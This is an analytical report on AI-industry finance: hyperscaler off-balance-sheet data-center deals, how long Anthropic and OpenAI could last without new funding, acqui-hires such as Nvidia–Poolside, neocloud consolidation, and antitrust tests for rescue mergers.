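Free cash flow also leaves out the "shadow borrowing" described earlier. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) describes the best-known case, Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Meta owns 20% of the venture that holds the campus, and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own the other 80%. A separate financing company, Beignet, borrowed about $27 billion for the project, around 90% of its value.

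Meta will rent the campus under leases that can run until 2049, but it has the option to leave every four years. If it leaves, the campus goes up for sale, and Meta has to make up the difference if the price falls below an agreed minimum. For example, if the minimum were $20 billion and the best offer $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion. Meta would be most likely to leave, and buyers would be likely to offer the least, when there was little demand for more AI data centers, so the guarantee could cost Meta a lot of money in the middle of an AI bust.

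The lenders have little protection apart from Meta's promises. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, calculated that the project would have $1.12 available for every $1 of debt payments. If that income fell by about 11%, it would only just cover the payments.

Meta has a similar arrangement in El Paso, Texas, where funds run by BlackRock own 80% of the venture and another financing company sold about $12.5 billion of bonds. Fitzgerald puts the expected cost of the two campuses at $41 billion, of which Meta has promised to invest a fifth, or about $8 billion. Meta starts paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029. If it were building both campuses alone, its cash shortfall would already be larger. S&P has changed its outlook on Meta and on the debt of both projects to negative, a warning that it may lower their credit ratings.

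Alphabet's obligations are larger. At the end of September it had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that had yet to start (Rijo 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). It had also given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises for other companies' data centers and power equipment. Google's promise to cover Anthropic's rent in Kentucky is an arrangement of this type. The guarantees cost little while the tenants keep paying. If many AI tenants failed together, Alphabet could owe billions of dollars while its own cloud business was losing customers.

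The purchase commitments, by contrast, make a sudden halt in building less likely. They cover chips, servers, electricity and even video rights, and they equal more than four years of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate. A company that has signed such contracts can't easily cut its spending by 18% in a quarter. In a severe shock it would have to find savings elsewhere, perhaps by giving up takeovers or starting no new projects.

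### What could still make them cut

A fall in the share price is the most visible pressure. Alphabet's shares dropped 12.6% the day after its October results, their worst day ever, reducing its market value by about $500 billion. Amazon's fell about 7% in late trading, while those of Microsoft, the only one of the four with positive free cash flow, rose about 4%. Shareholders may have been reacting to excessive spending, but Alphabet had also disappointed them in its main business. Search revenue grew 12%, when analysts had expected 15%, and some investors feared that AI was drawing users away from search.

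A lower share price does little direct harm to the building budget. If Alphabet had sold its new shares at a price 12.6% lower, it would have raised about $1.6 billion less. Staff pay is a bigger weakness. Alphabet recorded $8.6 billion of share-based pay in the quarter, which used no cash. If employees lost faith in the shares and insisted on cash, the spending cut needed to break even would rise from 18% to about 35%.

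Losses on stakes in AI labs are less dangerous to the largest technology companies than they look. Alphabet reported an $8.66 billion loss on its shareholdings, compared with a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The company did not say which holdings had lost value, so the loss may have little to do with labs. The loss also used no cash, because a shareholding can lose value without anyone making a payment. Microsoft made a small gain of $207 million on OpenAI that quarter, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). A lab's collapse would hurt a hyperscaler more through unpaid cloud bills and guarantees than through the lost value of its stake.

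Weak demand would be harder to withstand. Signed orders, including $677 billion at Microsoft and $578 billion at AWS, protect the cloud companies only while their customers can pay. Meta makes money from AI mainly by improving its advertising, so it has less of this protection. It is also freer to cut spending, because fewer outside customers are waiting for its data centers.

Hyperscalers also depend on the weaker firms they are expected to outlast. Microsoft provided about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and it has already had to lower its 2026 plan because outside suppliers delivered late. The weaker firms depend on hyperscalers too. Schmedders points out that many apparently separate AI investments rely on the same few tenants. If those hyperscaler tenants reduced their plans, they could start a credit crunch even though nobody had missed a payment, because investors could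 mark down several projects at once and stop lending to new ones.

### The fear of falling behind

The usual reply is that none of these companies can risk stopping. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that AI was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and that Amazon had to invest to keep its lead. He also said that Amazon could fund its plan. He expects AWS, which brings in revenue at a rate of $184 billion a year, to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would take it past $360 billion. A company that expects this kind of growth loses far more by running out of data centers than by paying an extra percentage point of interest.

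The companies' actions are better evidence than their executives' statements, since an executive defending a huge budget would say the same things in any case. Alphabet stopped buying back shares, sold new ones and borrowed heavily to avoid building less. But investors were still willing to give it money at the time, so this shows how much Alphabet wants to build, not how much it could afford to build if they stopped for a long period.

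The fear of falling behind also depends on what rivals do. If a shock forced all four companies to cut spending by a fifth, none would fall behind the others, and each might be relieved to spend less. Such a joint slowdown is unlikely because Microsoft can pay for its current building out of its own cash and expects revenue at Azure, its cloud business, to grow by 49% to 50% in the next quarter. Amazon and Alphabet would have to assume that Microsoft would keep building while they cut back.

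## How long could independent labs last without new funding?

If investors stopped funding OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs would have to rely on their cash, their customers' payments and any money that backers had already promised. A lab's runway is how long it can do this, and equals its cash plus promised funding, divided by the cash it loses in a year. A lab that has $60 billion in the bank and $20 billion promised by a backer, and loses $40 billion in cash a year, has a runway of two years.

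This calculation assumes that the yearly loss stays the same, which is unlikely for an AI lab. The big labs have agreed to pay for more compute each year, and many of their customers can leave at short notice. If the lab in the example lost $80 billion next year instead of $40 billion, its money would last one year.

### Anthropic's savings

The simple formula can't be used to calculate a runway for Anthropic, because the company was not losing cash. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that its operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, while it spent only $482 million on property and equipment. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it.

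In November, Anthropic raised about $91.6 billion from its stock market listing and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven chip and cloud companies (Anthropic, 2026). Early reports of $81.3 billion from the listing counted only the 980 million shares in the original offer, before the banks running the sale used their option to buy 147 million more. Together with the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September, Anthropic had about $250 billion, before fees.

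In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter to $16.96 billion, but its operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic had rented $5 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than compute booked years ahead. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

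### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because the company kept signing contracts and partly because writers counted different things. The $518 billion in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story from September, came from a confidential draft of the listing documents. It covered six partners:

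| Partner | Commitment in the draft ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | 161.2 |
| Google | 111.1 |
| Amazon | 110 |
| xAI | up to 84.5 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 |
| AMD | more than 20 |

Anthropic said it would have to pay about 80% of this total whether or not it used the compute. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft deals add up to almost exactly that share.

Some of the deals had grown by the time Anthropic published its prospectus in late October. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion, of which $441 billion (70%) could not be cancelled. Mowshowitz estimated all commitments at roughly $800 billion. Global Data Center Hub (2026) explained in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that Anthropic had left its own total blank and that its published categories overlapped, so readers couldn't simply add them up.

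Anthropic gave the missing figure in November as $895.4 billion, then raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. It is the broadest of these totals, covering purchases and leases through 2045, but it excludes an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for computing on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031.

How long a lab can last without new funding depends more on when its payments are due than on their total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in a year, slightly less than the first year's compute payments alone.

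Anthropic's customers have made far smaller commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract.

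### How long Anthropic's money would last

The table shows what Anthropic's total income and costs would be from October 2026 to December 2030, in billions of dollars, if it raised no more money after its listing and bought no compute beyond what it had already ordered. Other costs, such as salaries, are assumed to stay at their third-quarter level of about $23 billion a year.

| | Revenue rises by a fifth, then stays flat | Revenue stays flat | Revenue halves |
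|---|---|---|---|
| Cash after the listing | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Revenue | 346 | 288 | 144 |
| Contracted compute | -452 | -452 | -452 |
| Other costs | -96 | -96 | -96 |
| Left at the end of 2030 | 48 | -10 | -154 |

If revenue stayed flat, Anthropic would run out of money around the end of 2030. If revenue halved immediately, the money would last until about the middle of 2029, assuming that compute payments after the first year were spread evenly. These rough estimates count shares given to employees as a cash cost, so they understate how long the money would last. They also exclude any cuts Anthropic would make.

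Revenue would not have to grow much to close the gap. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) projected that Anthropic's revenue over the next four quarters would be $81.7 billion if growth slowed sharply, about a fifth more than in the flat case, and $193.6 billion if growth continued at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans around a scenario near the tenth percentile, meaning that it expects growth to be better about nine times out of ten.

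A credit crunch of a year or two would therefore probably not force Anthropic to sell itself, but a long slump in demand could, because its compute bills would keep rising while revenue fell.

### What Anthropic could cancel or postpone

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $276.2 billion or more, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach, although it can also drop any capacity block that Microsoft never delivers.

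The contracts with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, are much easier to leave. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts their full value at up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Leaving would save Anthropic about $37 billion a year, but it would lose a lot of compute. SpaceX could also cancel first, perhaps to lease the capacity to a tenant that paid more.

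About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can be cancelled or depend on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining financing or a permit. For example, $34.9 billion of its deal with the neocloud Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on a building. If a credit crunch stopped such suppliers from building, Anthropic would owe less and its cash would last longer, but it would later have fewer chips for training models. Cape Fear Advisors found that nearly all of these payments fall after September 2027, so losing these deals would do little to reduce Anthropic's bills before then.

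Anthropic can postpone some of its chip rent because Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic used them to cover $1 billion of rent and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

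An independent lab might also rent spare capacity to other companies if its contracts allow that, though it would earn less from this if demand slumped.

### OpenAI's shorter runway

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 (Radar Digital, *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026*, 2026). Its operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion, more than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, 2026, citing the *Financial Times*).

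OpenAI has also found it harder to raise money. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It then cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and had secured about $11 billion by early December (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*). That amount would cover about three months of losses at the 2026 rate.

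OpenAI is private and does not publish its accounts, so outsiders can't calculate its full runway. It probably won't run out of cash soon, since it announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, though some of that money was due later or came with conditions. The table shows how long different amounts of cash would last.

| Cash at the start of 2027 | Runway if it loses $45 billion a year | Runway if it loses $100 billion a year |
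|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 7 months | 3 months |
| $50 billion | 13 months | 6 months |
| $100 billion | 27 months | 12 months |

The last column shows what could happen if revenue stopped growing. OpenAI has compute commitments of about $750 billion through 2030, according to Radar Digital. Spread evenly over the five years from 2026, they come to $150 billion a year. OpenAI told investors in September that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year. Even if it spent all of that on compute, it would be $100 billion short each year.

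That is close to a worst case, because OpenAI may not have to pay the whole amount. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts at face value, though some of the figures are upper limits. About $300 billion is with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Most of the contracts have no published cancellation terms. If OpenAI can cancel cheaply, its money will last longer than the table suggests, but Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build for OpenAI, has a much less reliable customer.

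A shortage of money for AI explains only part of OpenAI's trouble. AI shares had fallen and investors were nervous, but the same investors had just put more than $100 billion into Anthropic, though at a valuation of $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion first expected. OpenAI had weakened its own case to investors in September, when it gave a revenue figure nearly $20 billion lower than the one it had given a month earlier. An investor in both companies told the *Financial Times*, "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI." A deeper shock would probably force OpenAI to look for a rescuer while Anthropic still had enough savings to last for years.

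### Smaller labs

The French lab Mistral and the American labs Reflection AI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines each raised around $2 billion in a single round in 2025. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $2 billion would have paid for less than three weeks of that spending.

A small lab can outlast a large one. A company that loses $400 million a year can survive for five years on $2 billion, but it can't train models on the scale of the largest labs. Runway measures only how long a company can survive, and a lab can often extend it by no longer trying to build frontier models.

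### Would the labs' suppliers rescue them?

A backstop is a promise, or sometimes only an expectation, that a stronger party will help if a company runs short of money. Anthropic has several in writing. Zinner reported that Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion more through December 2030 and Amazon for up to $15 billion. Google's offer shrinks by up to $10 billion if Google uses its option to buy shares alongside the listing. Google did buy shares then, so less may remain.

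If customers left and Anthropic slowed its expansion, it could lose access to much of this promised support when it most needed money, so the calculation above leaves that support out. Google can delay part of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon releases its money in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for using its compute. Broadcom's notes can only pay Broadcom's own rent.

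Some of OpenAI's best-known arrangements offer even less protection. Its $250 billion contract with Microsoft commits OpenAI to buy cloud services, without obliging Microsoft to fund OpenAI. Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but only under a nonbinding letter of intent. In the February 2026 round, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depended on conditions.

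The backers might still choose to do more than their contracts require. Amazon has signed contracts worth $248 billion with the two labs, according to AIStockWire, about 43% of its cloud unit's $578 billion in signed orders. If Amazon lent a struggling lab $10 billion and the lab spent it all on Amazon's cloud, Amazon would get its cash back as revenue, minus the cost of running the data centers, and would keep a large customer. Without the loan, it might be left with unused data centers. A backer could also ask for cheap shares or better access to the lab's models in return.

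This reasoning works for a lab with a temporary shortage of cash. But if a lab's customers have left for good, each new loan postpones the loss and makes it larger.

Backers are also less able to rescue a lab if the same shock hits them. Amazon already spends more than its operations bring in, so it would have to borrow to save a lab. The seven companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in November all sell chips or cloud services, and an AI slump would reduce their sales too. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, is especially exposed. It sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion in October 2025, partly to pay for its investment in OpenAI. If AI shares fell sharply before OpenAI needed help, SoftBank would raise less by selling shares and would find it harder to borrow against the rest.

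### Would the government?

The US government could borrow money for a rescue even if every AI company was in trouble. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance chips. Under such a guarantee, lenders would accept lower interest because taxpayers would cover their losses if the borrower failed. OpenAI was planning to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and critics accused it of asking the public to insure a private bet.

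Friar wrote within hours that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that it should be allowed to fail if it made mistakes it couldn't fix. But the previous month, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers. A tax credit lowers the cost of building but doesn't commit the government to repaying anyone's loans.

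David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the United States had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. This is a good reason not to rescue one badly run lab, but it is weaker if several developers get into trouble together, or if a lab's unpaid bills threaten the banks and insurers that financed its data centers. In the second case, the government would have a reason to protect those lenders, and it could do so without saving the lab.

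## How do large companies absorb weaker AI firms?

If no backer or government rescues a failing lab, a stronger company may still want its researchers. Since 2024, large technology companies have often recruited researchers through acqui-hires, in which they hire a startup's key staff and usually license its technology without buying the company.

### How an acqui-hire works

Nvidia's deal with Poolside, a startup that built coding models, is a recent example. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license the software that Poolside used to make its models, and offered jobs to 109 of its staff. The licence is non-exclusive, so Poolside can keep using the software and license it to others. Poolside plans to pass the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027, according to *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia is also investing $1 billion in the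 remaining company for a stake of about 8%, which values it at $12 billion before the investment.

Poolside told its investors that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". Its three founders are staying, whereas in most earlier deals the founders left first. But the newsletter Latent Space estimated that the 109 people were the overwhelming majority of Poolside's technical staff.

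Buyers like licensing a startup's technology and hiring its staff because it is fast and they can choose what to take. A company that buys a whole startup also gets its debts, leases, lawsuits and unwanted products. A buyer that only licenses and hires avoids most of these, and may also avoid a merger review. The licence fee gives the startup's investors a reason to agree, and the licence protects the buyer from claims that its new employees brought stolen technology.

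The table lists the main deals. Most of the prices come from press reports and not from the companies.

| Buyer and startup | Date | Price ($ billion) | Who moved | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Inflection | March 2024 | about 0.65 | Two co-founders and most staff | A company selling AI to businesses |
| Amazon, Adept | June 2024 | about 0.33 | Chief executive, other co-founders and most staff | A small maker of AI agents |
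| Google, Character.AI | August 2024 | 2.7 | Both founders and about 30 researchers | The chatbot app and most staff |
| Meta, Scale AI | June 2025 | 14.3 | Chief executive and a few colleagues | The data-labelling business |
| Google, Windsurf | July 2025 | 2.4 | Chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff | The coding product and most staff |
| Nvidia, Enfabrica | September 2025 | about 0.9 | Chief executive and other staff | The rest of the chip company |
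| Nvidia, Groq | December 2025 | 20 | Founder and most staff | A cloud service running on Groq's chips |
| Nvidia, Poolside | August 2026 | 6, plus 1 invested | 109 staff | The founders and a small company |

In a similar deal, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI's shares instead of a licence. Google was still seeking such deals in August 2026, when it proposed to pay $1.5 billion for the technology and staff of Mechanize, a startup that builds virtual environments for training AI (SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026)).

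### What happened to the companies left behind

None of the three labs that made these deals in 2024 kept competing at the frontier. Inflection turned from its consumer chatbot to business software, and that November its new chief executive said the company had stopped trying to build next-generation models. Adept said at the time of its deal that training its own large models would have taken a lot of fundraising effort. It kept only its work on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. Character.AI said it would make more use of other developers' models.

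Much of the research continued inside the buyers. Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, became a leader of Google's Gemini models, and Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI. This roughly fits the consolidation view, and the researchers now have far more compute than their startups could afford.

Windsurf lost its independence within days after OpenAI's agreement to buy it for about $3 billion fell through. Google hired its leaders, and then Cognition, a rival maker of coding tools, bought the product, the brand and the rest of the company, reportedly for about $250 million. Within a month, Cognition had laid off 30 of the staff and offered the other 200 or so money to leave. Scale AI lost business from Google and OpenAI, which did not want a supplier partly owned by Meta, and cut about 14% of its workforce.

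Groq has done better. It appointed new leaders, raised more money and reached a valuation of $3.5 billion in August 2026, Dina reported. That is only about a sixth of what Nvidia paid for the licence and the staff.

Character.AI, which did worst, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), a little over two years after its deal with Google. It estimated its assets and its debts at between $50 million and $100 million each (AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026)).

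Character.ai announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the winning bid for its app, brand and AI models was just over $32 million. Of that, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney offered another $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The two bids total about 2% of what Google paid in 2024.

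This price is a poor guide to what other AI companies would fetch. Families had sued Character.AI over chatbots they blamed for teenagers' suicides and self-harm, and 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale because it included users' private conversations (Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Google also faced some of the lawsuits and joined Character.AI in settling several in January 2026.

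Faisal (2026) reported in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that the winning bidder was a new firm owned by a venture fund, not a large AI company. Google already had the researchers it wanted, so it had little reason to bid for an app with 21 million user accounts and a lot of legal trouble.

### How SpaceX took in xAI

In February 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired all of his AI lab, xAI, including its staff, models, data centers and debts. SpaceX paid entirely in its own shares. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the combined company.

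xAI needed a richer parent company. Bloomberg reported that the lab had used up about $7.8 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025. SpaceX earned money from rocket launches and satellite internet, and investors were eager to own it. Its $40 billion of debt financing in the autumn of 2026 shows how much more easily a combined company can raise money.

Few labs could do the same. Musk controlled both companies, so he didn't have to persuade a skeptical buyer that xAI was worth $250 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have no sister company of that size.

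SpaceX, which merged with xAI, has agreed to rent some of xAI's compute to Anthropic, so not all of it will go to xAI's own models. A company that absorbs a lab can decide that the lab's chips earn more rented to a competitor than used for the lab's own research. The loss to overall AI progress may be small if the competitor makes better use of the chips.

### How neoclouds lose their independence

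A neocloud's value is mostly in its buildings, chips and contracts, so a large company would gain little by hiring its staff. Different parts of the business can go to different owners.

When a neocloud fails, its customers can take over its leases. Many neoclouds lease a building, fill it with chips and rent most of the capacity to one large company. After a failure, that company can pay the landlord directly and keep the data center running. US bankruptcy law makes this easier because a bankrupt firm can usually transfer a lease to a new tenant that is able to pay, even if the landlord objects. Meta and Anthropic already rent buildings from developers such as Applied Digital and TeraWulf without a neocloud in between.

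Lenders often lend to a separate company that owns the chips and holds the customer's contract, so they can take control of both after a default. If they are owed $800 million and sell the chips for $600 million, they lose $200 million, and the buyer can charge lower rents than a rival that paid full price. While demand is strong, the lenders would probably make more by keeping the chips running than by selling them.

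A rival can also buy the sites. CoreWeave tried this in July 2025, when it agreed to pay about $9 billion in shares for Core Scientific, one of its landlords. Core Scientific was a bitcoin miner that had been through bankruptcy, and its old mining sites had the electricity supply that AI data centers need. CoreWeave expected owning the sites to save it more than $10 billion in future rent.

The deal failed because CoreWeave planned to pay in its own shares. Core Scientific's shareholders would have received 0.1235 CoreWeave shares for each of their own, worth $20.40 when the companies signed. Every $10 fall in CoreWeave's share price cut the offer by about $1.24. By the vote that October, the offer was worth less than Core Scientific's own share price, and the shareholders rejected it. CoreWeave remained Core Scientific's tenant. A sharp fall in AI shares could stop other takeovers paid for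 in shares, unless the target's shares fall at least as far as the buyer's.

Having an owner in common can make a merger easier, as it did for xAI. In November 2025, the video platform Rumble agreed to buy Northern Data, a German neocloud, in a share deal worth about $767 million. The cryptocurrency company Tether was a major investor in both and promised to rent computing capacity from the combined business.

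Nvidia has tried to keep neoclouds independent. In September 2025, it promised to buy any capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others, through April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. It bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares in January 2026. It has also reportedly agreed to rent back 18,000 of its own chips from Lambda, another neocloud, for about $1.5 billion.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to support neoclouds, because it could lose sales if Google or Amazon, which design their own AI chips, took them over. But Nvidia's promises to neoclouds would cost the most in a slump, when they had the most unsold capacity and Nvidia was selling fewer chips. *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*, a newsletter from The Information, asked how many of these companies the market and Nvidia could support.

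### Will four-fifths of neoclouds disappear?

The research firm Gartner (2026) predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030, because of cost pressure and because they are too similar to one another. This includes neoclouds that merge or sell themselves as well as those that go bankrupt. To reach 80% by the end of 2030, about a third of the remaining independent companies would have to do so each year.

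The forecast rests on an expected revenue shortfall. Gartner calculates that AI data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their investment and financing costs and earn a 12% return, but expects them to get at most $3.6 trillion (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). Gartner also expects that most neoclouds, which lack the hyperscalers' other income, won't recover their spending on today's chips before newer ones replace them.

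Gartner expects customers to spend $66 billion on rented AI infrastructure in 2027 and $174 billion in 2030 (Gibson, 2026, *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*). CoreWeave and Nebius alone plan $64 billion to $66 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 (Sirois, 2026, *CoreWeave's Demand is There, $41.6B of Corporate Debt Remains*). That is about as much as Gartner expects the whole market to bring in the following year, so either the two companies are building far too much or Gartner's demand forecast is too low.

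The latest results from CoreWeave and Nebius suggest demand is stronger than Gartner expects, at least for now. CoreWeave's revenue rose 168% in a year, and it had about $132.5 billion of signed orders. It raised prices by about 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter. Nebius charged over 20% more per chip-hour than in the previous quarter. It said advance payments covered the full cost of the equipment for its new contracts, compared with 50–60% a quarter earlier.

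CoreWeave could fail despite strong demand. In the quarter, it lost $709 million and paid $846 million of net interest, 23% of its revenue. But its finance chief said it didn't need to issue unsecured bonds at current interest rates, partly because it expected about $9 billion of advance payments and deposits within three months. Contracts on more than 130,000 of its chips end in 2027. If customers renew them at good prices, Gartner's claim that chips become obsolete before they pay for themselves will look much weaker.

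Gartner could still be right about how many neoclouds will disappear even if most of their compute stays with its current owners. Suppose there are 100 neoclouds and the largest 10 own 85% of the chips. If 80 of the others close or are sold, the forecast comes true, but less than 15% of neocloud compute changes hands. In June, Gartner (2026) expected neoclouds to win about a fifth of a $267 billion market by 2030, which is compatible with a few large survivors. A wave of failures among small neoclouds seems likely because so many depend on short-term loans, but it would matter much less to frontier AI than the failure of CoreWeave.

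### What would change in a crunch

Most of these deals happened while investors were competing to fund AI. Poolside is the closest example of a company caught in a credit crunch. At the end of 2025, it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 chips. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster, according to Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy*, which cites a letter to shareholders seen by the *Wall Street Journal*. Eight months later, Nvidia paid $6 billion for a licence. Poolside's investors did well, but the company had lost the chips it needed to train larger models.

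In a funding crunch, a company like Poolside would probably get a much smaller licence fee than Character.AI got from Google. Part of a licence fee is the cost of outbidding rivals, and Google had to do that because Character.AI's founders could easily have raised more money. If a lab is about to miss payroll, a buyer can wait and hire the researchers without paying for a licence. The researchers still find work, though perhaps not together, and the investors lose everything. Those losses would make investors less willing to fund the next lab.

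Buyers would be short of cash too, but small labs cost little compared with data centers. The eight deals in the table came to about $48 billion over two and a half years. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spend that much on capital expenditure in about three weeks. Even a hyperscaler with negative free cash flow could find $650 million for another deal like Inflection's. Very large deals are less certain, because Nvidia paid for more than half of the $48 billion and its income depends on the data center boom.

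An acqui-hire of OpenAI or Anthropic would be much harder, though one almost happened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any employees who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of roughly 770 threatened to go. Altman returned to OpenAI within days.

If Microsoft hired away OpenAI's researchers now, the remaining company would probably be unable to pay for its $250 billion cloud contract, and Microsoft would lose one of its largest customers. Google would have the same problem with Anthropic. Buyers choose acqui-hires partly to avoid taking on a company's debts, but these labs owe many of their debts to the most likely buyers. Those buyers would have more reason to lend the lab money or to merge with the whole company, paying in shares as SpaceX did.

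## Would competition authorities allow a rescue merger?

A competition authority can oppose a merger even if the buyer, the target and the target's creditors all want it. In the United States, a merger is illegal if it may substantially lessen competition, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask a court to stop it. A hyperscaler with its own frontier models would probably face such a challenge if it bought a leading lab. It could use the failing-firm defense, arguing that the lab would otherwise leave the market, so competition would shrink either way.

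### The American tests

The US Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1930. International Shoe had bought a rival, McElwain. McElwain had committed to buying large amounts of hides before shoe prices fell, and it owed banks about $15 million. The FTC ordered International Shoe to give up McElwain. The Court overturned the order, mainly because the two firms sold to different kinds of customers. It added that buying a company that is about to fail does not harm the public if there is no other prospective buyer.

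In *Citizen Publishing* (1969), the Court made the defense much harder to use. Tucson's two daily newspapers had fixed prices jointly and pooled their profits since 1940, and argued that one of them, the *Citizen*, had been failing. The Court rejected the argument because the *Citizen*'s owners had not been planning to close it and had not tried to sell it to anyone else. It also put the burden of proof on the companies. Congress loosened the rule for newspapers the following year.

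The US Merger Guidelines of 2023 draw three tests from these rulings, and the merging companies must pass all of them:

- The target will probably fail, which usually means that it will soon be unable to pay its debts.
- It has little or no chance of reorganising successfully in bankruptcy.
- It has searched in good faith for other buyers and found no reasonable offer that would keep its assets in the market and do less harm to competition.

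An offer counts as reasonable if it is above liquidation value, the most that anyone outside the market would pay for the assets.

The Trump administration surprised some lawyers by keeping the merger guidelines written under Biden, according to Vedder's *FTC and DOJ affirm commitment to Biden era merger guidelines*. In January 2026, an FTC lawyer said the agency was relying on them to assess AI mergers, according to Brown's *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (2026).

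### When a company is weak but not failing

A company that can't pass these tests may still argue that its market share exaggerates its future strength. This argument comes from *General Dynamics* (1974), in which the government challenged a merger of two coal producers based on their past sales. The Supreme Court allowed the merger because one of them, United Electric, had already promised most of its remaining coal under long-term contracts and had little left to compete for new business.

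A lab without compute is in a similar position. It might have 20% of today's customers but be unable to train the model it needs to keep them. Unlike United Electric, which could not easily find more coal, a lab could rent more chips once it had money again.

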